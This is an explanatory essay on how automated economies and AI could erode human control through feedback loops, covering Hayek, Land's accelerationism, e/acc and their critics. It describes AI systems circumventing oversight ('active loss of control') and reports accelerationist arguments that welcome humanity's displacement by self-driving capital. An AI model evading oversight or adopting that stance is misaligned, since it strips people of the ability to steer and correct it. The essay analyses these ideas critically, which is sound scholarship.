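# Loss of Human Control through Feedback Loops in Automated Economic Systems

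## What does it mean to lose control of an automated economy?

An automated economic system is a market, a firm or a whole economy in which machines collect data, analyse it and act on it with few human decisions in between. A small example is a supermarket chain whose software counts today's sales and orders tomorrow's stock. Stock exchanges, where trading programs respond to one another's orders, are a larger one. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends automation to work that used to need human judgement. In all these systems, the result of one action becomes data for the next, which creates a feedback loop. Some writers fear that such loops could lead to economic outcomes nobody chose, faster than people could notice and correct them. Others reply that markets have always regulated themselves and work better that way.

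Accelerationism is a family of views that favor intensifying the self-reinforcing growth of technology and capitalism instead of restraining it. Its best-known theorist, the philosopher Nick Land, equates that growth with intelligence. Far-right extremists use the same word for something different, a plan to hasten social collapse through racial violence.

### Two kinds of feedback

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a system's output returns as its input. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives what has become a standard economic example. When a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises. Users then economise or switch to substitutes, and people who know of other supplies bring them to market, which reduces the shortage.

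Positive feedback amplifies changes, good or bad. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes two Amazon booksellers whose repricing programs reacted to each other until one book cost more than $23 million, which made a sale impossible. In a hypothetical version, one program always asks 99% of its rival's price, and the rival always asks 127% of the first one's. Each full round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.27, or about 1.26, so a $50 book passes $23 million after 57 rounds. If the rival asked 101% instead, the product would be just below 1 and the price would drift slowly down. Whether a loop runs away depends on how much of the change it feeds back each round.

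Most economies contain both reinforcing and balancing feedback loops, and growth driven by one loop usually meets resistance from another. *Leverage Points*, a summary of the systems analyst Donella Meadows's ideas about where to intervene in a system, gives the example of an epidemic, in which infections cause more infections until a balancing loop sets in. Reinforcing feedback is therefore no reason for alarm by itself. The danger depends on how far the growth has gone when the balancing loop takes hold, and on whether people still have a part in that loop.

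### Prices as an information system

Hayek used the tin example to argue that no planning board could collect the knowledge an economy runs on before it went out of date. That knowledge is scattered among many people, who know such things as which machine is idle, which ship is sailing half empty, and what a particular customer will tolerate. Prices get around this problem by condensing the knowledge. A manufacturer who sees the price of tin rise knows to use less without needing to know why. Hayek called the price system "a system of telecommunications" whose users watch a few dials, and concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", who knows the local facts.

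Hayek argued that nobody consciously controls a market, and that this is its great merit because it lets people use far more knowledge than any single mind could hold. That makes it hard to say what losing control of an economy would mean. One answer is that in the market Hayek described in 1945, nobody planned the outcome, but human wants and judgements went into every price, and people decided how to respond to prices. Automation can keep the prices but remove the people who make those judgements and decisions.

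*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI weakens both old reasons for leaving decisions with the man on the spot. It turns local know-how into data that a firm can copy and move, and it lets a single decision-maker process far more of that data than a human mind can. The paper's early examples predate modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies ran a system that prescribed when each shop should mix dough, call in extra staff or hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said the company's co-founder, Debbi Fields. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 it had a system that generated each store's replenishment orders automatically.

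Their model makes the argument exact. If local knowledge cannot leave the local manager's head, the model returns Hayek's answer, and the manager should own the shop. Suppose instead that the knowledge can travel. Let there be N shops, of which headquarters can process the information of K. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and let α, between 0 and 1, be the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager could get alone. Then, for similar shops, central ownership creates more value whenever

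λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten shops and an α of 0.2, the condition requires a λ above 6.2 if headquarters can follow two shops, and above 1.24 if it can follow all ten. Centralisation may still be better below these thresholds, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Better information processing raises K, which weakens the case for leaving decisions to the man on the spot.

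The economist Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI can also move knowledge from the center to local owners. In a franchise, headquarters holds much of the unwritten skill in areas like marketing and managing suppliers, while the local owner follows a manual. AI might give the owner enough of that skill to forecast demand and manage stock without the parent company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves allow for exceptions where machines have little data on a rare situation, communication is delayed, or the law keeps a human in charge. This dispute is about who will hold the right to decide, and it leaves open whether they will use it. For example, a café owner may own the whole shop but make very few of its decisions if software forecasts demand, orders stock and sets prices.

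### What control is

Definitions of "loss of control" usually concern control of an AI system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) reviewed the literature and found no agreed definition, though the phrase generally covers situations in which humans can no longer effectively manage, direct or intervene in what increasingly capable AI systems do. That usage is too narrow for an economy, because people care more about whether the shops have food than about whether they can direct the software.

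Chin and colleagues start from what people want. To be in control, by their definition, is to be able to choose goals that are within reach but would not come about by themselves, and then to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, since it comes whatever anyone does. Nobody controls a lottery win either, since an honest player cannot bring one about reliably. Their account has four requirements:

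- People must be able to set goals, and to change them when circumstances change.
- They need a working control loop, which senses the state of the world, decides what to do and intervenes, over and over.
- The loop needs enough capacity for the disturbances it meets. A heating system too weak for a blizzard fails here, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year.
- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole well enough.

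In an economy, this kind of control means that people can set its goals, see the results and intervene in time. A government that wants low unemployment must be free to choose that aim, receive figures that describe the present labour market, and have some measure that works before the damage is done. It does not have to direct every firm. As Chin and colleagues put it, a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without commanding each sheep. A state can similarly change a tax and let people and firms respond to the resulting prices, so this kind of control is compatible with Hayek's market.

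The definition is so broad that a person who misses a train has lost some control. Its proponents accept this. They regard such losses as an ordinary part of life and care mainly about whether people can recover from them. But with so broad a definition, the term "loss of control" does not indicate how bad a situation is unless one also specifies who has lost control and of what.

### One system and everyone's direction

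A firm's managers have the authority to switch off pricing software that goes wrong, but humanity has no managers with comparable authority. Chin and colleagues distinguish control by individuals, by coordinated groups such as companies and states, and by humanity as a whole. They hold that humanity differs from a company in kind as well as in size. It has no central authority, stated objectives or designed control loop, and its aims emerge from markets, culture and the competition of ideas.

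People can therefore keep control at one level while losing it at another. A delivery company that loses a truck can send a replacement and still serve its customers. If a driver steals the cargo, he is in full control of the truck, but the company has lost control of the delivery. The two booksellers on Amazon are closer to the economic case, because each seller set its own pricing rule and the two rules together produced a price that was useful to neither. On a larger scale, every firm might supervise its own software competently while the economy as a whole developed in a way no one had chosen. People can also lose control through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it.

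*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts a distinction from the International AI Safety Report. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight. Oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and change or stop it in time. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure or because they trust the systems' decisions. People could gradually lose control of an economy in this passive way even if every program followed its owner's instructions.

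Humanity has steered its economy at least once, so it has control to lose. Chin and colleagues use the ozone layer as an example. Scientists detected the thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, the bans took effect, and the layer began to recover. Sensing, decision and intervention all worked at the scale of the planet. But the problem involved a limited group of chemicals, and it unfolded over decades, which gave a slow feedback loop time to act.

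### When the review comes too late

Suppose a retailer lets software place some of its orders without a person's approval, and managers review the arrangement every four weeks. If the number of such orders doubles every week, it grows 16-fold between reviews. If it doubles twice a week, it doubles eight times between reviews and grows 256-fold. Doubling the speed of the process therefore makes the number of orders at the next review 16 times as large as it would otherwise have been. In general, a quantity that doubles every d weeks grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over a review interval of T weeks.

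Suppose the software places 1% of all orders on the day of one review. If its share doubles every week, it places 16% by the next review, and the managers can still halt it while their staff handle most of the work. If its share doubles twice a week, it reaches 100% after about 3.3 weeks and can grow no further, so by the time the managers meet, people no longer approve any orders. If staff need another week to carry out a decision, the 16-fold growth becomes 32-fold and the 256-fold growth becomes 1,024-fold.

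The retailer could restore the old margin by meeting every two weeks. It could also slow the process down, or have other software watch it continuously, though people would then depend on a machine for what they see. Meadows's *Leverage Points* leans towards slowing a system until technologies and prices can keep up, because delays are often hard to shorten. Public institutions have the same difficulty. Elections come every few years while opinion shifts continuously, an example Chin and colleagues give alongside the thermostat. The arithmetic shows that a review schedule that was adequate last year can fail even if nobody has changed it. Whether any real economic process doubles every week is a question for evidence.

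### A crash, a lasting loss of influence, and extinction

Warnings about runaway economies often conflate three outcomes that differ in how much harm they do and how long it lasts. The mildest is a temporary crash. In the Flash Crash of 2010, ordinary trading algorithms without AI entered a rapid feedback loop and briefly brought down the stock market. People lost control of prices and then regained it.

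In a lasting loss of influence, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but can no longer set or change the direction of the economy they depend on. This could happen through gradual disempowerment, in which machines slowly replace people in the economy, the state and culture. It could last through entrenchment, in which a path becomes harder to leave over time. The third outcome is extinction, the death of everyone, and it is the only one that is permanent by definition.

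Stix and colleagues sort cases by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They call the mild and containable cases "deviation", the grave but still containable ones "bounded" loss of control, and the maximally severe and permanent ones, such as extinction, "strict" loss of control. A lasting loss of human influence is hard to place on this scale. It is highly persistent, but the economy might grow quickly while it happens, and Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence when they plotted their scenarios. They excluded human disempowerment from their study because of its uncertain nature.

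Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the next. The Flash Crash shows that a feedback loop can move faster than traders can respond, but the market also recovered. Anyone who argues that automation will cause people to lose their influence has to explain why no such recovery would follow. Anyone who argues that it will cause extinction must also explain why an economy that people cannot steer would stop providing what they need to stay alive.

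## What do accelerationists say about an economy that measures itself?

Nick Land's philosophy offers one explanation of why people who lost influence over an automated economy might never regain it. On this view, capitalism is a self-reinforcing process that people have hosted but never directed, and machines are gradually taking over the parts that used to need human judgement. Land led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes his central project as a three-decade study of capitalism, artificial intelligence and the limits of human agency. According to Epoch Magazine, Land treats trade, empire, labour and law, the usual starting points for histories of capitalism, as surface effects of economic and technical systems that keep amplifying each other.

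Land's most systematic statement of the idea is *Teleoplexy*, an essay in 21 numbered paragraphs that Urbanomic published in 2014. The title is his own word for self-reinforcing growth that behaves as if it had a goal. The essay is hard to read, and even an admiring text on Urbanomic's website calls it "cogent and obscure".

### The argument of "Teleoplexy"

In plain words, the argument has six steps:

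1. People divert resources from immediate consumption into better equipment, as a fisher does who stops fishing for a week to make a net. Land borrows this point from the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk. Investment figures can confirm it. Land adds that saving and technical improvement form a single process, which is more a choice of vocabulary than a finding.
2. Better equipment raises output, and some of the extra output pays for still better equipment. Because the circuit stimulates itself, it normally speeds up. Growth statistics can test this.
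3. An explosion is dangerous and rarely lasts, so societies try to contain it. Land therefore describes government and regulation as a "controlled explosion". Historians could check how much of politics fits that description.
4. Market prices estimate what capital is worth, and they steer investment towards the more productive and competitive firms. Economists can test the estimates by comparing the price of an asset with what it later earns.
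5. Computerised financial markets produce these estimates automatically. Since the computers are themselves capital, capital has begun to measure itself. The share of trading that programs carry out is a matter of record. Land's further claim, that self-measurement is what such markets are ultimately for, is metaphysical, because no trading record could show it to be false.
6. A system that measured itself well would arrive at the prices under which technology develops fastest. Money would then flow into automation, self-replication and self-improvement, and finally into an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines at an increasing rate. This is a prediction, though Land gives it no date.

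Whether such growth explodes depends on how the return on equipment changes as equipment accumulates. Suppose a country's equipment yields 10% a year and the country reinvests half of that. Its stock of equipment then grows by 5% a year and doubles about every 14 years, which is ordinary compound growth. Now suppose the yield rises in proportion to the stock, so that it reaches 20% once the stock has doubled. The first doubling takes 10 years, the second 5 and the third 2.5, and all the later ones occur within 20 years of the start. If K is the stock and K₀ its initial size, growth at the rate dK/dt = aK² makes K infinite at time 1/(aK₀), which is 20 years in this example.

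Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. No real economy could reach it, so some limit would have to take effect first. If yields fall as equipment accumulates, growth slows instead. The explosion Land describes requires yields that rise or at least don't fall, and the essay contains no data on yields.

The boldest claim in "Teleoplexy" is that the process is "indistinguishable from intelligence". Markets gather scattered knowledge, as Hayek argued, and move resources in response, so researchers can test part of this claim by comparing market forecasts with those of people or computers. It is harder to establish whether a market has purposes of its own. Land grants that the purposes he has in mind look just like what biologists call teleonomy, the goal-like behaviour that natural selection produces without anyone intending it. If no observation can distinguish the two, evidence cannot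 settle the question. The danger does not depend on the answer, because a process with no purpose could be just as hard to stop.

Land also accepts the old complaint that the means of production have become its ends, but he does not see this as a problem. People built machines to serve their wants, and now much of the economy exists to build and improve machines. He thinks that asking "Which kind of future do we want?" already sides with stability, because the question assumes that present human wishes should govern what comes next. Whether they should is a dispute about values, which growth statistics cannot resolve.

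### Obstacles to self-measurement

Land admits three obstacles to the measurement he describes. The first is that prices are relative. The price of a lathe is the amount of money it exchanges for, and the value of money changes with how scarce money is and how much there is to buy. Every price could double without any lathe becoming more productive. Land considers converting prices into facts about the physical world an extreme theoretical challenge.

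Much of the value of capital also lies in the future. A share is a claim on income that nobody has earned yet, so its price includes a forecast. A company without a product can raise billions on what investors expect of it and spend the money on engineers and factories. People thus work today on the strength of values that may never materialise, and someone who looks only at current production will miss much of what is happening.

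Market estimates of the value of capital are also self-referential, because the market is part of the capital it values. The estimates change that value, so they have no fixed target. If investors mark up a chip maker's shares, the firm can raise money cheaply, build plants and come to justify the higher price, whereas a markdown may cause it to fail for lack of funds.

Land thinks these problems impede the inquiry "formidably, although not invincibly". He also mentions smaller problems. Governments and firms have reasons to manipulate prices and statistics. Ownership law is written for human or corporate owners, so it misdescribes capital that increasingly runs itself. Official statisticians may count a home computer or a 3D printer as a consumer good when its owner uses it to produce things.

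Land makes a larger concession in §19, near the end. He thinks digital networks, companies, research institutions, cities and states will probably obscure the approach to his singularity and alter its outcome. Such bodies respond to more than prices. An intelligence explosion through the US National Security Agency, for instance, would have its own distinct features. Land thinks some of these paths could conceivably prevent the singularity altogether, perhaps in the name of "friendly AI" or of a "singleton", a single authority over the world's decisions. He also allows that left-wing accelerationists might deliberately use a state to do this.

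If a firm or a government can bend or abort the process, humans still have some control over it, so the concession leaves more room for control than Land's reputation suggests. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can blame any shortfall in acceleration on an institution that got in the way. A fair test would require specifying in advance which institutions slow the process and by how much. Land accepts that research might disconfirm his expectation, but the essay ends by asserting that only the finished hyperintelligence could fully understand itself, which would mean that no human researcher could settle the question.

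### From 1994 to 2017

Land had been working on the idea for twenty years by then. His *Meltdown*, which he presented as a talk in 1994, is closer to science fiction than to economics. In it, a "technocapital singularity" captures the Earth as trade and technology speed each other up. Markets "learn to manufacture intelligence", and governments try to take control as social order crumbles. Land describes humans as a "drag" on capital and predicts that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

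*Meltdown* also lists ten dates at which culture crosses a threshold: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gaps between them halve each time, from 256 years down to one, as the doubling times do in the example of rising yields. If the series continued, it would converge on 2012, but no singularity occurred that year. The gaps are exact powers of two, which suggests that Land derived the dates from a formula rather than from economic records.

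Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) explains the whole theory in terms of feedback. It describes capitalism as a positive feedback circuit in which commerce and industry stimulate each other, and which becomes more automatic and autonomous as it tightens. "It grows in order to grow," Land writes. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." He traces the idea to Karl Marx, who in 1848 supported free trade because it would hasten revolution, and to the French thinkers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who proposed in 1972 to "accelerate the process" of the market instead of withdrawing from it. The name came later, and Alex Williams, writing in e-flux, credits it to Benjamin Noys, a critic of the idea.

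Land's 2017 essay leaves out the detailed discussion of prices and adds the claim that the time available for decisions is shrinking. Land argues that people wrongly assume they will have as long to think about the next problem as they had for the last. A retailer makes the same mistake if it keeps to its four-week reviews as its software speeds up. As a result, Land says, public debate about acceleration begins "just in time to be too late". This is the claim of Land's that bears most directly on human oversight, and researchers can test it by measuring how long an institution takes to decide and how fast the thing it governs changes. Land did not measure either, and institutions can also speed up.

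### The left-wing version

Left accelerationists want to keep the technology but use it for different ends. Their founding text is the *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), which Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published on the website Critical Legal Thinking. They credit Land with the sharpest account of how capitalism speeds things up, but object that he confuses speed with acceleration. They argue that capitalism moves fast, but only within limits set by profit. They want a "navigational" acceleration, a search among possible futures in which people can change course.

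They also argue that capitalism develops technology more slowly than it could, because patent wars hold inventions back and research goes into slightly better consumer gadgets. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast a three-hour working day, yet work has spread into what used to be free time. They therefore see existing factories, logistics networks and financial systems as a "springboard" to something beyond capitalism, and see no need to destroy them. Critical Legal Thinking's *#Accelerationism* (2014) applied this to automation. It predicted that machines would bring on a crisis of consumer capitalism, whose result would depend on which political groups organised around the new technology and how they shared out the gains.

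An economy that measures itself would suit the left accelerationists, provided that people read the measurements and set the goals. Williams and Srnicek urge the left to master big-data analysis, network analysis and agent-based models, which simulate an economy as many interacting individuals. The 2008 financial crisis showed the danger of trusting models blindly, but they blame the authority people gave the models, not the mathematics. Their favourite precedent is Cybersyn, a computer network with which Chile's socialist government tried to coordinate state industry in the early 1970s. They acknowledge that it failed and attribute the failure to the political and technological constraints of its time.

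Srnicek and Williams define democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", which resembles Chin and colleagues' idea of control, that people should be able to choose goals and reach them reliably. They want to combine a central plan with looser networks, hoping to avoid both tyranny and "a capricious emergent order beyond our control". They say people should control the central authority collectively, but they also defend secrecy and exclusion as political methods, which are hard to reconcile with control by everyone. The plan also could work only if machines can bring enough local knowledge to the center, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model depends on the same condition.

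Land rejected the whole project in 2017. He wrote that capital is whatever makes society accelerate, so anything that accelerated it consistently would be capital, and an anti-capitalist accelerationism could never gain momentum. This reply is true by definition, so it conveys no information about the world. If a planned economy did develop technology faster than a market economy, Land could just call the plan capital. Three years earlier, in §19 of "Teleoplexy", he had treated left accelerationists as a real threat to the outcome he expected.

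### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, trusts the market instead. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its announcement to a May 2022 tweet by someone using the name Beff Jezos. Forbes later exposed him as Guillaume Verdon, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. Verdon now runs the hardware company Extropic.

The movement's theory begins with physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) argues that the universe favors arrangements of matter that capture more energy and turn it into entropy, a measure of disorder. On this view, life does this well, intelligence does it better, and firms and states are larger organisms that compete for the same resources. The notes describe capitalism as a form of intelligence, an idea they credit to Land, because it directs resources to the organisms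 that are useful to civilisation as a whole. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up. The physics can in principle be tested, but the conclusion cannot, because a fact about which arrangements of matter are likely does not tell anyone which to prefer.

Their case against central control is stronger. It relies on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to the variation in fitness within it. Suppose half of a market's capital belongs to firms that triple their capital each round, and half to firms that only maintain theirs. Capital grows on average by a factor of 2. After one round, the faster firms hold three quarters of the capital, and the average factor rises to 2.5. If every firm had doubled its capital, the average would have stayed at 2. Rules that make firms more alike can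 therefore slow improvement. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* adds that regulators rely on models simple enough for people to understand, and that no complex economy will follow such models. But "fitness" here means success at growing, and the theorem doesn't show whether that kind of growth benefits people.

The investor Marc Andreessen gave these ideas their widest audience. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) credits Land with the term "techno-capital machine" and lists him as a patron saint alongside Beff Jezos and bayeslord. The machine is again a positive feedback loop, in which specialisation and trade lower prices, lower prices leave people with money to spend, and their spending leads to new goods and new technology. Andreessen also wants to put intelligence and energy into their own feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity".

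Andreessen's manifesto leaves out Land's indifference to humanity. "It serves us," Andreessen writes of the machine. His loop depends on human buyers, whose wants he considers endless, while Land's could continue without them. Statisticians can gather evidence on this disagreement by measuring how much of an economy's spending still comes from households. E/acc's founders are closer to Land on this point. In their notes, they profess no particular allegiance to biological life and expect intelligence to move into other materials. Introducing *The No-Human Future*, his 2026 essay on Land, Vincent Lê says that the optimists who expect technology to bring something near paradise have misunderstood accelerationism.

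Andreessen agrees with critics that machines take choices away from people by making decisions for them, calling this "undoubtedly true". But he believes that material abundance more than makes up for it by giving people freedom to shape their lives. That is plausible for a person who no longer has to compare insurance policies, but less clear for a whole society, because wealth gives people more to choose from within an economy without necessarily letting them change its direction.

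### Growth, delay and power

The e/acc movement was mostly dead by 2026, according to *The Slow Death of the Accelerationist* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The movement's arguments have lasted better. On New Year's Day, Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reissued Horowitz and Andreessen's (2026) discussion of the manifesto.

Most of the manifesto is about the benefits of growth. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors capture about 2% of the value of their technology, which leaves 98% to the rest of society. He writes that by 2019, hundreds of years of the upward spiral had produced more jobs, higher wages and higher living standards than ever before. He expects the same of AI, because people will always want more and will always have something to trade. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* (George, 2026) argues the same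 and calls the opposite view the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. The historical record does support Andreessen on growth, but it comes from economies in which people did most of the work and made most of the decisions, so it is weaker evidence about an economy in which they do neither.

Andreessen's second reason is that delay will kill people. AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and he calls the deaths that result from slowing it down "a form of murder". He cites nuclear power as a precedent. President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants in the United States by 2000, but the country did not build them, and Andreessen blames excessive caution. Haste may also lead to deaths, however. Suppose that a year's delay causes B deaths and reduces the probability of a catastrophe that would kill L people by p.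 The delay then saves more lives than it loses if p × L is greater than B. If B is one million and L is eight billion, the break-even value of p is 1 in 8,000. Andreessen gives no estimate of p, and he lists "existential risk" among the names of what he describes as a campaign to demoralise society.

Accelerationists also warn that restraint concentrates power. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Precautionary Empire* describes a coalition of "baptists and bootleggers", a phrase that recalls how preachers and illegal sellers both gained from bans on alcohol. In technology, sincere advocates ask for rules to protect the public, while established companies support the same rules because they keep out competitors. Beff Jezos and bayeslord argue that when everything depends on a few people at the top of a hierarchy, the whole system fails if those people become corrupt. Andreessen Horowitz invests in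 young companies, so it has a stake in the claim that rules keep out competitors. That claim is also among the easiest to test, because economists can compare the market shares of large and small firms before and after a rule takes effect.

Opponents of e/acc's market optimism can share this worry about concentrated power, since a market without rules may end up with a few dominant firms. Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, discussed the risks of concentrated power in their debate in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). They also discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI, and how open-source software would change who benefits.

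## What do the critics of accelerationism argue?

Critics of accelerationism raise four main objections. Some argue that the growth of machinery has replaced the purposes it was meant to serve. Others argue that accelerationists confuse speed with direction, or that they describe capital as an agent and so hide the owners, workers and laws that drive it. Critics from AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI, fear that competition will remove every restraint on acceleration. These objections are not all compatible, because critics who think runaway acceleration is a myth have little reason to fear it.

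### Means and ends

The oldest objection is that a tool is worth having only for what it does, so an economy has gone wrong once people work mainly to build and feed its machinery. Mackay and Avanessian's 2014 anthology of accelerationist writing, *#ACCELERATE#*, traces the idea to Karl Marx, who wrote in 1858 that the worker in an automated factory becomes a part of the machine. In the 1970s the French Marxist Jacques Camatte went further, concluding that factories and labour now existed for capital rather than for human beings, and that people's only option was to reject the whole system and leave it.

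Textbook growth theory contains a precise version of this complaint. Suppose a country's output is K^(1/3), where K is its stock of machinery. A fixed fraction of the machinery wears out each year, and the country invests a share s of its output in replacing and adding to it. In the long run, consumption is proportional to (1 − s)√s, which is greatest when s is one third. If the country invests two thirds instead, it ends up with 2.8 times as much machinery and 41% more output, but its people permanently consume 29% less. Rising output therefore does not prove that an economy serves people better.

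A market optimist can answer that households own the machinery, directly or through their pensions, and will invest less when they would rather consume. That argument is weaker if firms reinvest their earnings by rule, because the people who want to consume may then not be the ones who decide how much to invest.

Land accepts that means have become ends. He responds to the charge, which he calls the Perennial Critique, by explaining where he thinks it comes from. He argues that people who study a system tend to first notice the part that stabilises it. Engineers, for example, study the regulator, and economists study central banking. He also writes that "It is the prison, and not the prisoner, who speaks," meaning that the existing order has people to speak for it, while a future that has not arrived has none.

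This may explain why the objection is so common, but it has no bearing on whether the objection is correct. It also fits some of the critics badly, since Marx and Camatte did not defend the status quo. Land's fallback argument is that such critics want to restore a lost original order. That may be true of Camatte, but it is not true of Srnicek and Williams, who want automated factories and a society that has never existed.

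Land also needs a standard for judging the growth of capital. He describes it as a gradient of "absolute but obscure improvement", but if the process can't be judged by human wishes, it is unclear who could call it an improvement. Alex Williams raised this problem in e-flux, calling Land's theory "incapable of justifying itself" except perhaps through the force of its style. The philosopher Reza Negarestani's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (TripleAmpersand Journal, 2025) is harsher, attacking a position that "immunizes itself against reasons". Land comes close to accepting that description in his 2017 introduction to accelerationism, reposted by Obsolete Capitalism (2017): "The process is not to be critiqued. The process is the critique".

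Vincent Lê reads Land more sympathetically. *The No-Human Future* presents Land's work as a long attack on human narcissism, the assumption that reality revolves around people even though everyone dies and no human value lasts for ever. According to Lê, Land believed around 1988 that an insurrection against capitalism was the best way to break this habit of thought, but by 1993 he thought capitalism's own technology was a better way. Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026) quotes a later passage in which Lê says that Land is committed to "an absolute – if inhuman – knowing of the real", and that people can contribute only by getting out of the way.

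Lê's reading makes Land more consistent, but Land's answer to the critics still fails. The universe may well be indifferent to people, but they can still want their economy to serve them. On Lê's account, Land too always saw capitalism as a means to an end.

Negarestani has since distinguished two kinds of agency that Land conflates when he equates capital with intelligence. In *A Darkness unto Itself* (2026), published in TripleAmpersand Journal, he points out that a system can act and reorganise itself without having to justify its commitments or revise them in response to reasons. He thinks today's AI is gaining the ability to act without the ability to answer for its actions. He also warns that people can keep "formal discretion" after losing their real agency. For example, a company's directors might still vote on every investment when none of them could explain what the investments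 were for.

### Speed and direction

Left accelerationists argue that Land confuses speed with acceleration, an objection that is basically about direction. *Seven Prescriptions for Accelerationism* (Reed, 2014) compares the economy to a fairground ride that spins its passengers nauseatingly fast without taking them anywhere.

Physics supports the comparison even more strongly than Reed needs, because neither speed nor acceleration guarantees progress towards anything. A rider moving at 10 metres a second around a circle 31.4 metres in circumference is always accelerating, because her direction keeps changing, but she returns to her starting point every 3.1 seconds.

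Reed never names Land in the main text of her essay. She addresses supporters of Srnicek and Williams's manifesto and suggests "reorientate" as a more honest name for what they want. She also rejects the hope that intensifying capitalism's contradictions will break it, because the system came out of the 2008 crisis stronger. The cultural theorist Steven Shaviro agrees, recalling in *No Speed Limit* (2015) that the US government rescued the big banks, which then resumed the practices that had caused the collapse. The rescue was negative feedback that returned the economy to its old path. Anyone who proposes making things worse until something better emerges has to explain why the next rescue would fail.

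Shaviro and Williams both accuse Land of using only half of Deleuze and Guattari's theory, in which capitalism dissolves old customs but also brings them back. Williams's example is the era of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan, when deregulation went together with a revival of Victorian family values. He adds that Land cares about a purely negative freedom, the freedom of capital from human interference. Williams instead wants a positive freedom, in which people set rules by reason and live by them.

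Williams also uses Negarestani's argument that Land's runaway process relies on computation, which proceeds in separate steps and rounds off its measurements, whereas nature is continuous. In a complex system such as the weather, tiny rounding errors grow until the forecast is useless. If an error of 0.1% doubles every day, it exceeds 100% after ten days. This is a good reason to doubt that markets could ever measure themselves as accurately as Land imagines, but it gives little reason to think they cannot run away. The two Amazon booksellers' programs had no accurate model of the book trade, and their prices still ran away.

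The left's complaint that capitalism produces little more than slightly better gadgets is outdated, given the rapid progress of AI. The distinction between speed and direction still holds, because it does not depend on whether technology is stagnating.

Accelerationists who trust the market can reasonably reply that nobody knows the right direction in advance, and that competition finds it by trying many at once, while a planner tries only one. Shaviro questions how much information market prices can reflect. He borrows Keynes's distinction between risk, which people can express as a probability, and uncertainty, which they have no basis for calculating. A price can reflect the known chance of a bad harvest, but not a probability that nobody can estimate. Hayek could respond that a market only has to adapt to surprises, as it does when a source of tin disappears. That defence works only if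 people survive the surprise and the market adapts in time.

Shaviro also argues that planning will happen in any case. He writes that no corporation really works by responding to price signals, because large firms plan centrally to manipulate supply, demand and profit. This goes too far, since firms plan around the prices they pay and charge. But it fits Walmart, which generates its orders centrally. Shaviro mentions the critic Fredric Jameson's suggestion that a communist society might want to take over Walmart's distribution system. For Shaviro, the important question is whether the planners answer to the public or only to managers and shareholders.

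He is just as doubtful about the "maximal mastery" over society that Srnicek and Williams hope for. If technology can escape the purposes of the capitalists who developed it, it can also escape those of the socialists who inherit it. Reed asks who would do the accelerating and is troubled that the public is absent from the manifesto. She also notes that voters choose governments every four or five years, while damage to the climate builds up over far longer periods. Elections are too infrequent to supervise software, yet protecting the climate requires commitments that last beyond the next election.

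Left accelerationists also struggle to distinguish their kind of progress from capitalism's own. O'Sullivan (2014), in *The Missing Subject of Accelerationism*, attributes this to the lack of an account of who the new politics is for and who would carry it out. Without that account, left accelerationists can say that the economy should be steered, but not who would steer it. The objection about direction shows that fast growth does not determine where an economy is heading, but it does not show that anyone can change its course.

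### Owners, laws and workers

Benjamin Noys objects to the idea that capital acts at all. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025), he argues that the movement turned technology "from a social reality into a mythic force". He writes that people who see technology this way stop asking who controls it and can only merge with it. He credits Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim's *Prometheus and Gaia* (2022) with showing that accelerationists have more in common with some of their opponents than either side admits. Fluss and Frim found, for instance, that the philosopher Bruno Latour relied on myth in writing about Gaia and the Earth, just as accelerationists did in writing about machines. Noys admits that his own earlier criticism had a similar weakness because it overemphasized will and choice.

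Noys (2014) gives the more concrete evidence in *Malign Velocities*. One of his cases is the Detroit car industry of the 1970s, where new machines were supposedly replacing workers. Radical Black workers argued that much of this so-called automation was a speed-up of the assembly line in unsafe conditions. An observer who looked only at output per worker could have credited better machines for gains that came from exhausting the workers.

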